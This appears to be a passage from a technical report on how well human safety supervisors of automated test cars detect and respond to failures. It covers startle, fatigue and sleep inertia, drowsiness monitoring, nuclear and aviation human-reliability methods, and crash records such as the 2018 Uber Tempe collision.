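Being startled may not slow the response. In *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task (2023)*, 28 adults and teenagers sat on a sled that lurched sideways as if a car were swerving. They had to turn a steering wheel to a mark as soon as the sled moved. When a very loud tone sounded a quarter of a second before the movement, they lifted their hands after 169 milliseconds instead of 194. Adults also touched the wheel sooner, after 435 milliseconds instead of 470, but teenagers didn't. An earlier sled experiment by Graci, Griffith and colleagues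 found a larger gain for adults, from 216 to 161 milliseconds.

These participants knew which movement to make, and the tone may have helped just by warning them. A sound that speeds up a prepared movement does not help a supervisor who has prepared the wrong movement or none at all.

The pilots' heart rates are another reason to doubt that arousal explains most errors. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls, yet far fewer pilots began the recovery correctly in the surprise stall. Startle can't be excluded, because skin conductance rose more in the surprise stall and the pilots rated that stall as more startling. But their surprise ratings rose much more, from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, while their startle ratings rose from 1.2 to 4.3.

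Lack of time can cause the same errors without either reaction. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite an experiment in which drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had 6 seconds to take over and 29% when they had 3. Even a calm driver can't choose the right response to a hazard they haven't found. The steering fault in example (b) leaves so little time that even a supervisor who expected it would probably leave the lane. Example (a) allows enough time to stop, so if an attentive supervisor brakes too late there, a wrong expectation is the more likely cause.

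## How do fatigue and long shifts change the response?

Experiments on ordinary drivers suggest that both poor sleep and long periods of monitoring can impair a takeover. A supervisor who slept badly may have their eyes shut when the car fails, and even a well-rested one may be slow to recognise the failure after watching the road for an hour. The closest evidence on professional supervisors comes from interviews and from Waymo's account of its own testing, but neither reports how response times change over a shift.

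### Sleepiness and task-related fatigue

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), which covers the company's test drivers, separates fatigue that comes mostly from poor sleep from fatigue that comes from the task. A short night, some medicines or a condition such as sleep apnoea can cause sleep-related fatigue. Long, repetitive work can cause task-related fatigue even in someone who slept well. A supervisor can have both at once, and their effects add up.

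The task itself can tire people in two ways. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes passive fatigue, which develops when people have too little to do, from active fatigue, which follows sustained mental effort. Passive fatigue is more likely in a supervisor on an empty motorway, and active fatigue in one monitoring unreliable software in a busy city. A break can relieve either kind, but it can't make up for a lost night's sleep.

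Sleepiness can keep a supervisor from noticing a failure at all. UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, a report by German insurers' accident researchers, classes drivers as moderately tired when their eyelids close for about half a second to a second at a time. In the steering fault of example (b), the correction must take effect within 0.67 seconds, so one such closure could take up all of that time. A person whose eyes are open may still not be fully awake. Favaro and colleagues cite research on "local sleep", in which parts of an awake person's brain go into a sleep-like state, possibly including areas involved in steering.

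Task-related fatigue also weakens detection. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers began responding worse to test signals after 40 minutes of automated driving, and their brain activity changed over a similar period. In the classic vigilance experiments, most of the decline came in the first 15 minutes, so the research doesn't point to one safe stint length.

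Fatigue can also delay reactions, make movements less accurate and impair judgement of risk. In example (a), an extra half-second of delay would turn a stop 4 metres short of the obstacle into a collision at 19 mph. Lack of sleep may harm accuracy more than speed, according to an analysis of earlier experiments cited in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025). A sleep-deprived supervisor could therefore pass a reaction-time test and still choose the wrong action.

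The UDV study shows how far drivers' awareness can lag behind their first movement. It tested 60 people in a simulator in 2016. Half had slept just under five hours on average and drove late in the evening, while the others had slept almost eight hours and drove during the day. Half of each group used automation and the rest drove manually. The short sleepers received the takeover request once they looked moderately tired, and the rested drivers received it after about an hour.

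Ninety percent of the tired drivers using automation looked at the road within 1 second and switched the automation off within 6 to 7 seconds. Ninety percent had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer after 12 to 15 seconds, up to 6 seconds later than drivers who had driven manually throughout. The researchers had told the drivers using automation that they didn't need to monitor constantly, so a safety supervisor, who does, should already know more about the traffic. The tired drivers had slept little and also drove at night, so the effects of lost sleep and the late hour can't be separated.

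*Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a 2025 review of 29 studies by Pan, Logan and colleagues, found that drowsiness tended to increase with the length of the drive and the level of automation. Younger drivers became drowsy more easily, but older drivers performed worse when they took over. The review identifies as a weakness that this research lacks confirmation on real roads.

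The experiments are much shorter than a working day. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) used 20 minutes of monotonous driving to create conditions for passive fatigue, but doesn't assume that every participant became fatigued.

### What supervisors report and what cameras recorded

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. Twenty-four said they had to pay much more attention when supervising than when driving themselves. Few said their attention declined, even over long periods, and some said it improved. But one driver described the work as "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day, which sounds more like active fatigue than boredom.

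The supervisors took regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. They worked on city streets, where they had to keep watching for other road users and software errors. Chu and colleagues suggest that these conditions, along with training and personal danger, may have kept them alert. They also acknowledge that participants may have been reluctant to admit lapses. Eight participants said an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal, and one company held supervisors responsible if they fell asleep.

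Google's early tests had very different results. In 2012 and 2013, the project that became Waymo let employees who hadn't helped develop the system use it on freeways after two hours of training. Cameras recorded brief episodes of sleep, and some people slept at the wheel for extended periods. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention, even though they knew the company was recording them.

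Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour, including phone use and signs of fatigue, in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because a longer session gives people more time to do something careless. But if the risk per minute were constant and the short sessions averaged 10 minutes, a session would have to last about an hour and a half to have a 66% chance of incautious behaviour. Most freeway commutes are shorter than that, so the risk per minute probably rose during a drive, though Favaro and colleagues don't give the sessions' average length.

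The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Google filmed untrained employees on freeways, whereas Chu and colleagues interviewed professionals who worked in city traffic about their own attention. Interviews are also a poor way to detect fatigue, because alertness can fall well before a person feels sleepy. Like Koopman and Osyk, Favaro and colleagues warn against relaxing standards as the software matures. They question a recommended practice under which test drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training.

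### When a supervisor falls asleep

In November 2025, a passenger in a Tesla ride-hailing car in San Francisco posted a 12-second video of the safety driver sleeping and then waking while the car was moving. The passenger said the driver fell asleep three times, according to Gitlin (2025), *Tesla safety driver falls asleep during passenger's robotaxi ride*, in Ars Technica. Another person wrote online that the same driver had fallen asleep on a different ride. The video supports only one of these episodes. Gitlin doesn't report how long the driver had been working, so it is unclear whether a long shift was to blame.

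A sleeping supervisor can't notice a silent failure, and waking them doesn't immediately restore their abilities. Tomzig and colleagues studied sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, in 24 volunteers. They asked the volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before and tested them in a simulator between 6 p.m. and midnight. On three drives, the volunteers could sleep for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. On a fourth, they stayed awake and listened to a podcast for 5 minutes.

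On a straight, empty road, the car then raised the seat, sounded a warning and gave them 30 seconds to press a button and take over. Takeovers took 16.4 seconds on average, almost ten times the 1.7 seconds available to start braking in example (a). This average includes drives in which people were already awake when the warning came, so it doesn't measure the delay caused by sleep alone.

Scalp electrodes showed how deeply each person had been sleeping. The warning woke people from the lightest stage of sleep on 10 drives and from deeper stages on 37. People woken from deeper sleep had almost twice as much slow-wave brain activity during the takeover as people who had been awake, and they rated themselves as sleepier. Yet their heart rates were about 10 beats a minute higher during the first 30 seconds of manual driving, and fast brain waves associated with mental effort also increased.

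Tomzig and colleagues call this combination an "arousal paradox" because some measures indicated low arousal and others high arousal in the same person. They suggest that people were still groggy and became stressed as they struggled with the demands of driving. The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it had no condition in which people woke up without having to drive.

A faster takeover also did not mean better driving. People took significantly longer to take over after waking from the lightest sleep, but not after waking from deeper sleep. Stress may have made them hurry after deeper sleep, but they made more driving errors over the following minutes. A company that judged a newly woken supervisor by a fast heart rate or a quick button press could therefore conclude too early that the person was fit to drive.

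Other research supports allowing more time. *Resync* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds and people drove significantly worse when they had 15 seconds to take over, while 60 seconds seemed sufficient. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), takeover took minutes for nine people who had napped in a simulator, though this isn't a minimum because they were under no time pressure. Even 15 seconds is far longer than a supervisor has in either example.

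A nap during a break can also impair a supervisor who returns to the car too soon. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic naps in automated driving* that the benefits of a nap appeared only after a period of impairment. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Seven passengers were injured on a 2011 Air Canada flight after a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking. Investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause of the incident.

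### What shift rules and drowsiness cameras can catch

Waymo's framework contains 20 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to fatigue before, during and after a drive. It sets no maximum shift length and does not report how much the measures reduce fatigue. It also leaves many decisions to the transport companies that employ Waymo's test drivers. The table adds some limits that follow from the evidence above.

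| Measure | What it can help with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift limits | Long hours of work | Poor sleep before the shift |
| Breaks | Monotony and growing tiredness | Lapses early in a stint |
| Later start times from one day to the next | Sleep lost when shifts change | Boredom on the road |
| Sleepiness surveys | Tiredness the person recognises | Tiredness the person hides or doesn't notice |
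| Drowsiness cameras | Drooping eyelids and nodding | An open-eyed supervisor who isn't thinking about the road |
| A second supervisor | Obvious signs of sleepiness | Subtle signs, or signs a colleague won't report |

When start times have to change, the framework recommends moving them later, for example by two hours a day, because earlier starts tend to disrupt sleep. Supervisors can also request extra breaks, and employers can give tired supervisors tasks off the road. A fixed break every hour could limit time at the task, but the Google sessions suggest trouble can start within half an hour.

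At the start of a drive or after a break, supervisors rate their sleepiness from 1 to 9. Those who score 6 or higher, which means at least some signs of sleepiness, should consider another break and then complete a new survey. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use these scores to judge performance, because that would give supervisors a reason to say they were alert. If a company punishes supervisors for being tired, low scores are weak evidence that they are rested.

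A drowsiness camera tracks the supervisor's eyes and head and can trigger a sound, a flashing light and a vibration in the seat. In Waymo's framework, it also sends video to several trained people, who rate the supervisor independently. They don't know whether the camera flagged the video or it came from a routine check, so a flag can't influence their ratings. The supervisor's manager can then suggest a break or have someone collect the supervisor and the car.

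This system can remove a tired supervisor before the next failure, but it may be too slow to help during a failure that has already begun. The framework's example scale lists eyelid closures of 2 seconds or longer as a sign that someone is very drowsy. At 40 mph, a car travels 36 metres in 2 seconds. If the obstacle in example (a) came into view just as the supervisor's eyes closed, the last chance to stop would pass before the camera could identify a closure that long.

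Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB are training software to distinguish resting with closed eyes from sleeping. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, someone who is resting needs about 10 seconds to be ready to act, while a sleeper needs at least two minutes. A supervisor may have less than 2 seconds, so the camera should treat both as emergencies.

A second person in the car doesn't solve the problem of fatigue. Waymo found that colleagues sitting beside the supervisor couldn't see the supervisor's face clearly and were sometimes busy with other work. Some were reluctant to report a friend, and some supervisors didn't want to appear tired in front of a colleague. Supervisors also relied on the colleague to notice their fatigue, or timed their breaks to suit the colleague.

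An awake but disengaged supervisor is the hardest to identify. A drowsiness camera probably would not have warned most of the test-track drivers who hit the object, because their eyes were open and on the road.

Waymo tests whether supervisors are responsive. If they haven't interacted with the car for some time, a voice may ask about the driving conditions, and they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they don't answer, the system may ask another question, and if they miss that one too, support staff may call them. Supervisors are allowed to ignore any question when they need to concentrate on the road.

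Such questions can make people more alert, but only briefly. Pan and colleagues found that tasks unrelated to driving reduced drowsiness but worsened takeovers, whereas asking people to monitor the road improved takeovers. A conversation about the surroundings may be a reasonable compromise. Cockram, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, cite a simulator study in which drivers with a voice assistant were less sleepy and 39% more likely to take over successfully.

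Cockram and colleagues tried a similar assistant with 40 ordinary drivers on a test track. It talked to 25 of them for two minutes near the end of a monotonous drive, asking what they could see around them. Drivers found it helpful for staying alert, but the researchers left takeover performance out of their analysis. The study therefore does not show whether a supervisor who can describe the surroundings would also notice that the car has failed to slow down.

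## What error rates do nuclear power and aviation assume for the first moments?

A standard method in nuclear power assumes that a control-room crew has no chance of diagnosing an abnormal event within one minute, and a 10% chance of still not having diagnosed it after ten minutes. When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond to a flight-control fault within about 4 seconds. Two fatal crashes showed that Boeing could not rely on this assumption. Neither assumption provides an error rate for safety supervisors, who have practised their main responses, braking and steering, for years.

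### How engineers put a number on human error

Engineers who assess the risk of a power plant need to know how often its pumps, valves and operators will fail. For the operators, they use human reliability analysis to identify possible errors, model how those errors could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each error. The supervisor failure probability in Koopman and Osyk's calculation is this kind of error probability.

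*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts ordinary performance at one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts. Exceptionally good performance is one error in 10,000 to 100,000, and poor performance ranges from one in ten to failure every time. Kelly and Boring warn that regulation creates a temptation to assume lower error rates than people can achieve. A developer who assumed that supervisors miss one failure in 10,000 would be claiming exceptionally good performance, but 28% of the test-track drivers hit the object.

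Many methods use a curve to estimate the probability of failure from the time available, on the principle that people with more time are more likely to respond correctly. Kelly and Boring caution that such curves can't be used to discover errors of commission. A curve may show how likely a supervisor is to brake too late, but not that the supervisor might press the accelerator.

### The nuclear diagnosis curve

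The most widely used method has been THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues developed for the NRC. Its reference work, Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, provides error probabilities for analysts to use in plant risk assessments. For diagnosing a single abnormal event, the handbook gives these values:

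| Time since the alarms | Standard probability of failed diagnosis | Cautious value for a first screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Analysts use the cautious values to find which errors could matter, then examine those errors in more detail. The standard values are medians with wide uncertainty. At 20 minutes, the handbook's range is 0.001 to 0.1.

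Timing starts when the alarms go off, so the crew already knows that something is wrong. The values also apply to the whole crew, not one person. A supervisor facing a silent failure has no alarm and, in most cars, no colleague with access to the controls.

The value of 1.0 at one minute means that the analyst gives the crew no credit for a diagnosis that quick. It isn't a failure rate measured by watching hundreds of crews. Kelly and Boring report that THERP draws on data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, along with expert estimates. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) describe THERP's evidence as sparse, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside nuclear power.

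The risk model at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland still uses THERP's curve. Kancev and Hausherr, who work there, re-estimated 25 operator actions using a different method for diagnosis, based on response times in simulators. The estimated probability of failure rose almost twelvefold for one action, from 0.0045 to 0.053, and fell from 0.014 to 0.0034 for another. The estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core fell by about a third. If two established methods can give such different estimates for the same trained operators, neither can give a precise figure for a driver with 2 seconds to respond.

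Some evidence suggests that such estimates overstate error rates. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, by Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, compared a simplified version of THERP with the results of simulator examinations for licensed plant operators. The operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. The method's estimates were about twice as high on average. It was fairly accurate where it predicted few errors, but considerably overestimated errors where it predicted many. However, the comparison covered what individual operators did after a diagnosis, so it did not test the diagnosis curve.

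### What happens to the estimates when time is short?

The British researcher Jeremy Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in 1986. The analyst first picks the general description that best fits the task. For a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed, with no real idea of the consequences, HEART gives an error probability of 0.55, with a range of 0.35 to 0.97.

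The analyst then adjusts this value for conditions that make errors more likely. A shortage of time for noticing and correcting errors can multiply it by up to 11. The calculation is

error probability = base value × [(11 − 1) × *a* + 1]

where *a* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the shortage applies. A supervisor with a second or two would justify a value of 1, which gives 0.55 × 11 = 6.05. A probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst caps the result there and assumes certain failure. Even if the shortage applied only one-tenth as strongly, the result would be 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, which also becomes 1. The calculation therefore can't distinguish between a supervisor who has half a second and one who has several.

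Emergency braking fits another HEART description better: a routine, highly practised, rapid task requiring little skill. Its base value is 0.02, which the full time-shortage multiplier raises to 0.22. The analyst's choice of description therefore lowers the estimate from certain failure to about one failure in five, without any new evidence about supervisors.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC derived from THERP, has a similar problem. As Kelly and Boring describe it, the analyst starts with a 0.01 probability of failed diagnosis and multiplies it by 10 if the time is "barely adequate", meaning about two-thirds of what the task normally needs. If the time is inadequate, the analyst assumes that failure is certain. The analyst lowers the probability for extra time only when the operators have more than 30 minutes.

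In example (a), the 1.7 seconds available to start braking is 63% of Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. That is close to SPAR-H's "barely adequate" time, for which the method would give a 10% probability of failed diagnosis. But the log-normal curve fitted earlier to those takeover times implies that 77% of drivers would start braking too late. Those were mostly ordinary drivers, so 77% isn't an estimate for supervisors either. Still, the difference between the two figures shows that a multiplier intended for control rooms can be badly wrong when people have seconds to act and their response times vary widely.

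A second person in the car doesn't justify multiplying two error probabilities together. In THERP, errors are dependent if one person's failure makes the other's more likely. Suppose that each person would miss a failure 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. At the level THERP calls high dependence, the chance that the second person also fails is

(1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55

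and both would miss it 5.5% of the time. Two people who have watched the same car brake correctly all morning probably share the expectation that it will do so again.

### Newer methods compare two ranges of time

The simulator-based method that Kancev and Hausherr tested assumes that response times follow a log-normal distribution. The analyst estimates the median response time, adjusts it for experience, stress and the quality of the displays, and calculates how many crews would fail to respond in the time available. The 77% above comes from the same calculation.

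The result depends heavily on the median. If the median were 1.14 seconds, the average for takeovers in manufacturers' test cars, and the relative spread stayed the same, 14% of supervisors would start braking too late in example (a), instead of 77%. The 14% is only an illustration, because those takeovers weren't a test of unexpected obstacles and nobody has established the spread for supervisors.

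Some of the method's adjustments may also be unsuitable for supervision. Kancev and Hausherr list a factor that makes a very under-stimulated operator 28% faster, but vigilance experiments suggest the opposite. The minus sign may be a misprint, but an analyst who copied it would predict faster responses from bored supervisors.

The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published in 2021, treats both the time available and the time people need as uncertain. The probability of running out of time, *P*t, is the chance that the second exceeds the first. The analyst separately estimates *P*c, the probability that people make a mistake even though they have enough time. The two combine as

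error probability = 1 − (1 − *P*t)(1 − *P*c)

This separation suits driving, where a late response and a wrong one can both cause a crash. Take a hypothetical supervisor who needs an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The time available varies by obstacle, with an average of 1.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3. If both times follow a bell curve and don't affect each other, the supervisor runs out of time in 37% of cases, even though the average response is fast enough. If the supervisor also takes the wrong action 5% of the time, the total failure rate rises to 40%.

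In IDHEAS-ECA, a version for assessing particular events, the NRC divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. It also lists conditions that affect performance, including familiarity with the scenario, mental fatigue and time pressure. These categories fit a supervisor's task well, but their error probabilities would still need checking against supervisors' performance on the road.

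Researchers have begun to apply this approach to automated vehicles. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) examined which factors from human reliability analysis could describe remote operators who assist a fleet of Level 4 vehicles. They treated the operator and the driving software as a team and looked for factors that affect both. Fatigue in the operator, for example, corresponds to degraded sensors or limited computing power in the vehicle. They also proposed a new factor for the software's maturity, which covers how much it has been tested and the range of conditions it can handle.

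Correa-Jullian and colleagues present this as a step towards a model of team performance. Their remote operators mainly classify objects and suggest manoeuvres, often at the vehicle's request, so the task differs from that of a supervisor who must notice a silent failure. But they warn that operators may not have enough time in real traffic to work out how risky a situation is, even when their role is supposed to exclude urgent safety decisions.

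### The 737 MAX and the 4-second pilot

Aircraft certification assumes that pilots will act much faster than THERP assumes control-room crews will. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In its required assessment of what would happen if MCAS did this when it shouldn't, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if necessary, follow the procedure they had already learned for runaway tail trim.

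The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX put the assumed pilot response time at 4 seconds. It also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor reading activated MCAS and set off warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts about unreliable airspeed. The crews didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

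In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the sensor fault or the warnings that would accompany it. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the US aviation regulator develop better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.

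The NTSB's criticism was that Boeing's test showed that pilots could counter a movement of the tail, but not that they would pick it out among other problems. It did not claim that 4 seconds is always too short. A developer could repeat Boeing's mistake by measuring how fast supervisors brake when a light comes on and assuming they would brake as fast when the car fails to notice a pedestrian.

### Do these figures transfer to driving?

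THERP's curve gives the wrong answer for driving if it is extended back to the first seconds. Its standard failure probabilities fall by a factor of ten every 10 minutes between 10 and 30 minutes, and extending that line back to 1.7 seconds gives a probability above 99%. But most of the test-track drivers avoided the object with only seconds to act, and the drivers in Mole and colleagues' study almost always kept the car on the road.

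Part of the explanation is the distinction between skill-based and knowledge-based behaviour, which Kelly and Boring take from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour needs little conscious control once a person has decided what to do. Knowledge-based behaviour is the slow problem-solving that people need in a new and unexpected situation. Braking for an obstacle is mostly skill-based, while diagnosing a reactor fault that doesn't match the procedures is knowledge-based.

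Supervisors can often act without diagnosing the failure. A supervisor who sees that the car isn't slowing for a pedestrian can brake without knowing whether the cameras, the software or the brakes' control signal failed. A reactor crew may have to identify the fault first, because different faults require different actions.

Other failures require the supervisor to judge why the car is acting as it is. When the car suddenly swerves, turning the wheel back is right if the car is malfunctioning but dangerous if it is avoiding a cyclist the supervisor hasn't seen. Years of ordinary driving provide no practice at telling the two apart. Even in example (a), the supervisor has to decide that the software won't brake before starting the practised movement.

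The comparison supports a strict rule for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer should not rely on supervisors to diagnose an unfamiliar failure within seconds unless they have rehearsed it. For example, if avoiding a collision depends on the supervisor realising that the car's estimated position on the map is wrong and working out which lane is safe, the developer should assume that the supervisor will fail.

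It is reasonable to assume that a practised response to an obvious danger will sometimes succeed, but these methods can't determine how often. In example (a), HEART gives a failure probability anywhere from 22% to 100%, SPAR-H gives either 10% or 100% for the diagnosis alone, and THERP's curve wasn't designed for this question. A developer that wants to use a lower figure would have to measure it by testing its own supervisors with failures they don't expect.

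## What do crashes and road records show?

Crash investigations can show in detail how one supervisor failed, but companies rarely publish how many failures their supervisors caught, so crash counts can't show how often supervisors fail. The most detailed record comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its supervisor was looking down at a phone. Other records describe a Waymo test driver who moved into a motorcyclist's path, and Tesla robotaxis that scraped poles and kerbs with a safety monitor aboard. Most of these people were professional supervisors on public roads, so the records reflect the real job more closely than experiments do, but nobody controlled the conditions.

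### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which uses data from the car and video of the supervisor, whom Uber called the vehicle operator.

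| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman but classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classed her as an unknown object that wasn't moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and never expected her to enter the car's path | Looking down |
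| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for 1 second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
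| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel | Began steering left |
| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Braked |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software paused whenever a hazard seemed to need very hard braking. This gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert.

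This was a silent failure for the operator until the last fifth of a second before impact. The car began to slow slightly 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because it was about to turn right at the next junction. A supervisor watching the road could have mistaken this for a sign that the car had detected the woman.

### How long would an attentive supervisor have had?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding. The 4-second estimate is measured from when the radar detected her, but the car was then finishing a bend, where drivers don't usually look outside their own lane. The 2-second estimate is measured from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the bend and the woman was entering the next lane, 74 metres ahead.

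According to the NTSB, full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car in time. This limit seems cautious because it is roughly the 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, and a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. With the formula from example (a) and the 0.92 g of braking that police calculated for that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, so the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking fully.

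Slowing the car, even without stopping it, could also have saved the woman by giving her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how the car's original emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have responded. It would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of 20 versions of her movements. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

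The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is reasonable, but the test-track drivers who hit the object showed that looking at the road doesn't guarantee a response.

The Tempe operator began steering about a second after she looked up, roughly as fast as the average test driver takes over, but by then she couldn't have reacted fast enough to prevent the crash.

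### What did Uber know about its operators?

The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres.

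Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, where operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it around the time of the crash.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which gave her plenty of time to learn to trust the car. But she had put the phone in place before the drive began, against company rules, so her attention did not simply drift. Investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed video of her earlier drives, so it is unclear when the habit started. They ruled out fatigue.

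Uber's supervisor had a good record before the crash. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included dummy pedestrians on a closed course. Uber had never disciplined her, and a few months before the crash it had rewarded her for her overall performance.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but managers rarely watched the video. In autumn 2017, Uber removed the second person from its cars and gave the driver that person's record-keeping. It put a second person back in the car when it resumed testing after the crash.

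Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. These numbers can't show how common phone use was, because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation. Most checks also followed a report of a possible violation, so they weren't a random sample.

### When taking over leads to the collision

In October 2018, a Waymo test driver who was watching the road acted quickly but hit someone. The car was driving itself at 21 mph in the middle of three lanes in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to merge into its lane, according to Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*. Waymo (2018) wrote in its collision report to the state that the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right-hand lane.

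A motorcyclist travelling at 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The car's rear corner and the motorcycle collided, and the injured rider went to hospital. The motorcycle was gaining on the car by only about 3 metres a second and had just come out from behind it. A glance at the mirror a second or two earlier might have shown an empty lane.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a post by the company's chief executive, says the software would have avoided the collision. In Waymo's simulation, the car slowed and moved slightly to one side within its lane. If the simulation is right, the takeover was an error of commission.

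The claim is plausible, since slowing down is a mild response and keeps the car out of the motorcyclist's lane. But TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* notes that Waymo released no data to support it. A simulation also has to assume what the merging driver would have done if the Waymo car had stayed in its lane, and Waymo had an interest in the result.

The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one similar case, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. Steering away may have been the right choice if the alternative was a head-on collision. Other vehicles struck the test car in 33 of the 37 cases, 25 of them from behind.

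A driver who takes over can't always tell whether it helped. Raffi Krikorian ran Uber's self-driving division for two years, and his team trained drivers on when and how to intervene. His magazine essay *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) describes how he crashed his own Tesla while its Full Self-Driving software, which requires constant supervision, was steering. According to the passages in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), the car was making a turn when the steering wheel jerked one way, then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall.

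Krikorian's memory of the crash is hazy, and part of his account comes from a son who was in the back seat. He doesn't know what the software was doing or why. Without the car's data, nobody can say whether he acted too late, turned the wrong way or made an unavoidable crash less severe. He was a private owner, not a supervisor at work. Knowing more about takeovers than almost any other driver did not prevent his crash.

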